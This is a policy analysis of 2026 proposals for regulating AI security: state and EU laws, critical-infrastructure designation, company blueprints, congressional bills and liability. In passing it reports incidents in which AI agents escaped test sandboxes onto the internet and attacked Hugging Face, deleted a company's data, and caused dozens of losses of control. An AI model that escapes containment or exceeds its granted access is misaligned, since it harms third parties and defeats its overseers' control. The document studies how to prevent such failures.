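| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, if unreleased | As in California |
| Permissions and networks | Yes | Only if the developer chooses them as a safeguard | As in California |
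| Monitoring | Yes | Indirectly, through incident response and oversight of internal use | As in California |
| Internal deployment | Mainly for models meant for the EU market | Yes, for catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

According to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 and the California and New York laws share a common core, which the company wants Congress to adopt. The only security measure on its minimum list for a federal law is protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. The list includes little about the operating environment, and it doesn't cover what an agent may access or how to isolate a test network.

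The fines differ much more than the duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A developer is more likely to worry about the publicity and about other governments copying California than about the fine. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance across the US and abroad.

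### What designation would change

Some campaigners want the US government to treat AI as critical infrastructure. Federal policy recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors and assigns each a lead agency. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, writes that these sectors receive, often free of charge, security software, warnings about current threats, and help with responding to incidents and keeping services running. Agencies also consider the list of sectors when deciding where to use their limited resources.

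Designation as critical infrastructure imposes few duties by itself. Power companies have to follow NERC CIP because Congress gave FERC authority over the reliability of the grid, not because energy is a designated sector. Pipelines were also designated, but their cybersecurity guidelines were still voluntary when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline. Designation could add duties indirectly, because the incident reports required by CIRCIA depend on whether a company belongs to a designated sector. A new AI sector could bring more developers under that law once its final rule applies, though many of them may already count as information technology companies.

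In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI, made the case for designation. In its report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that because many public and private services now depend on a handful of models, an attack on one of them, or on the data centres and chips behind it, could disrupt several sectors at once. Johnson also points to recent physical attacks, including Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres.

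ARI wants CISA to lead the new sector. Maksimov told Johnson that the agency's legal mission is to coordinate across government and that it already manages eight other sectors. ARI defines the sector to include model weights, chips, data centres, and systems for evaluating and aligning models. That definition would clearly cover test sandboxes, whereas a rule limited to control systems might not.

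Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector. But he told Johnson that the space and cloud industries have made similar claims, and he predicted a turf war over who would lead on AI security. If every industry that others depend on were designated critical infrastructure, the designation would be of little use in deciding whom to help first.

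CISA's position is also uncertain. At a House hearing in June, subcommittee chair Andy Ogles called CISA the lead civilian agency for critical infrastructure cybersecurity and said he would watch how it carried out its part of a new executive order on AI (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). By November, public discussion of the White House's AI task force no longer included CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. These warnings support ARI's view that CISA has useful experience, but the agency's absence from the discussion suggests that the White House would not choose it to lead.

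Designation would also do little for outsiders such as Hugging Face, because it mainly protects a sector from attackers. A lead agency could relay a warning between two companies faster than they managed in July, but it could not have forced OpenAI to keep its tests offline.

No designation seems to have followed by early December 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the federal approach still relied largely on a voluntary accord that President Trump and AI company leaders signed in September. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety.

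### Government checks before release

The US government already examines some models. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a process in which developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. According to the order, this is not a permit. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) objects that the White House plans to keep the testing framework secret and that the process has so far run without published criteria or deadlines. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

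De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities is reasonable. She compares such reviews with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could publish the level of cyber ability that triggers a review.

Even an open process of this kind would come too late to address much of the operational risk. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during OpenAI's internal testing. A government test just before release would also reveal little about how the developer stores its passwords or responds to alerts.

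### Rules based on ordinary security practice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, focuses first on the environment in which models operate. In September, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) urged legislators to base any new rules on established best practice. In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) blamed the year's incidents on companies that tested frontier models on internet-connected systems without basic precautions. It added that the developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they had monitored the tests poorly.

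EFF has no AI product to sell, but it has often opposed broad restrictions on software, so it has a reason to favor an explanation that supports narrow rules. Neglected precautions are still a good explanation for Anthropic's incidents and the missed warnings at OpenAI.

Ordinary practice is a weaker answer to the previously unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet in July. Complete isolation would have contained them, and software companies had kept dangerous programs in isolated sandboxes for a generation. But developers don't agree that every test should be isolated. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that specialists were considering whether to connect cyber tests to the internet to show what models can do in the real world. A rule requiring only best practice would let companies decide whether to isolate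 their tests, but requiring isolation might make some tests less realistic.

A legislator would also have to say which practices count. If the rule accepted whatever a company considers reasonable, it would have the same weakness as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lets organizations set modest targets.

### OpenAI's two blueprints

OpenAI published its first plan for a federal law in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The plan would require large developers to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within NIST, would test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

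The plan also calls for outside organisations certified by CAISI to regularly assess the security of models, highly capable internal deployments and the developer's internal monitoring. These assessments are probably the plan's most useful part for operational risk, because an assessor could examine who responds to alerts as well as what the model can do.

The reporting duty has a gap, though. The plan would have companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A developer could read that phrase as excluding an escape by a research model, such as the one that did most of the damage in July.

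thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* collects early reactions. One commentator found it unclear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release. Dean Ball, another commentator, thought it right to give the tests to a civilian agency working mostly in the open, because that would keep them from turning into a licensing system. The two points are related, since a body that can't refuse a licence also can't stop a dangerous release.

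On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for cyber defenders that draws on the July attack. It would extend duties to more companies, with governments requiring developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer AI applications and their users to secure the systems they control. This fits how permissions work, because a developer can't narrow the access granted by a token that its customer has issued.

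OpenAI has an interest in both plans. A federal law based on the June plan would replace state laws on the same risks, so the company would deal with one regulator instead of several. The October plan would share security work with customers and hosts, and it encourages governments to give defenders access to advanced AI, which OpenAI sells. But if everyone has a duty, a developer whose agent escapes can blame a customer's weak credentials. A law could prevent this by making the party that starts an agent responsible for containing it, even if the systems it reaches are poorly secured.

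### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government a much larger role. The document is unsigned, so readers can't judge whose interests it might serve. It uses the language of a political campaign and repeatedly compares AI with nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons.

Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would first define a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the safeguards required at each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was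 still in development.

Permanent examiners could question a company about problems as they arise, while yearly auditors may learn of them only afterwards. The warnings at OpenAI ran from May to July, and an auditor who came in September would have read about them in a report. An examiner in the building on 7 July could have asked why the tests were starting again and who had looked at the agents' message board. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and Apollo Research also bring in outsiders, but OpenAI chose both groups itself.

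The hazard scale is less suited to operational risk because, like OpenAI's tiers, it grades the model rather than what an agent can access. A laboratory can assign a pathogen a biosafety level and expect that level not to change, but an agent becomes more dangerous when someone gives it a new credential.

Six months is also very short, considering that NERC's changes for virtualization will have taken about twelve years. A quick first version that the agencies revise often might work, but examiners would be checking safeguards against a standard that keeps changing. The government would have to compete with the companies being examined to hire enough people who understand these systems. Examiners who spend years with one company may also come to see its problems as the company does.

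### Draft laws in Congress

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to test for serious risks and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review the developers regularly. To halt a model, the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and it could do so only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

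Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents has caused harm on that scale. The court's power might still have applied in July if a judge had thought a much larger attack was likely, but it is clearly meant for emergencies. The draft would override some state laws and bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic, whose models the government had shut down for 19 days, would benefit from that limit.

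| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would require | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June and October | Developers; from October also hosts, deployers and users | Risk tests, secured weights, incident reports; each party secures what it controls | Yearly auditors, certified assessors and CAISI | Enforceable penalties, not spelled out; CAISI could not block a release |
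| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Developers of the most advanced models; suppliers of military AI | Safeguards that match a hazard level | Federal examiners inside the companies | Civil liability and penalties for hiding or recklessly ignoring risks, in the part on military AI |
| Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describe it | The largest developers | Risk tests, safety plans, public reports, incident reports | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge could halt a model in an emergency |

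Several members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would also license independent organisations to assess developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act deals most directly with the operating environment. It would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should find the agents in their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

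Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October also covers operational failures. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for several severe risks, including autonomous agents escaping from test environments. Developers would have to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents. Such a duty would probably have applied to the July attack without anyone having to show that it could have killed people.

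None of this was law by early December. Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and may find some Republican support, but the Associated Press notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

### Liability for what agents do

A government can also leave the choice of controls to companies and make them pay for the harm their agents cause. In most negligence cases, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

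B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company could spend $20,000 (B) on narrower tokens to avoid an expected loss of $500,000 a year (P × L). If that loss fell on other people, the company would clearly be negligent to leave the tokens as they were, even if no regulator knew the tokens existed.

The main advantage of liability over prescribed controls is that the company knows its own systems better than an official does, and its duty changes as soon as a new danger becomes known, without years of consultation. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* argues that the incidents of 2026 have already changed what counts as "reasonable security". A company that connected an agent to its live database in 2024 could perhaps say that nobody expected trouble,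 but that would be much harder to say for a company that did the same now.

Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

But a victim can sue only if it knows about the harm and can trace it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing until the company told them. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. Suppose that each of 80 such cases caused $1 million in harm, and that only the victims in the reported cases sued:

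27 / 80 × $1,000,000 ≈ $340,000

The company would then expect to pay for about a third of the harm and would have too little reason to prevent the rest. To correct this, courts would have to award about three times the actual loss. Requiring companies to notify their victims would be simpler and would also let the victims repair their systems. The share of victims who could sue may be higher than 27 in 80, since OpenAI allegedly notified dozens of organisations privately.

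Small companies may be unable to pay for the damage their agents cause. If a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that could cause $50 million in damage, the threat of a lawsuit deters it only as much as a possible $2 million loss would. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to see the agent's permissions before setting a price. But insurers would need more data on how often agents do harm than anyone has published.

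Responsibility is also hard to divide. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings had a contract with PocketOS. PocketOS relied on Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, each of which could blame one of the others. Standard terms of service also usually limit what a supplier has to pay. The case against OpenAI over Hugging Face would be simpler, because one company trained the main model, ran the test and built the sandbox.

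Strict liability makes the responsible party pay even if it was careful, which avoids the argument about reasonable care. The EU's version, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects. However, only individuals can claim, and not for the loss of data they use professionally, so neither Hugging Face nor PocketOS could have used it.

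Liability works least well for the largest disasters, because no payment can make up for them and the company responsible may no longer exist. Prescribed controls can prevent a disaster, but only if somebody has thought of the right control beforehand. A government could therefore prescribe a few measures for the most capable models, such as isolation and a tested way to stop them, and rely on liability for the many smaller failures that no list of required controls would cover.

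Senators have discussed a combination of the two. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports on a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The joint US practices of October could help define it, even though they are voluntary. A developer that restarted its tests without checking its monitors and network limits would then have to explain to an auditor or a judge why it had ignored published advice.
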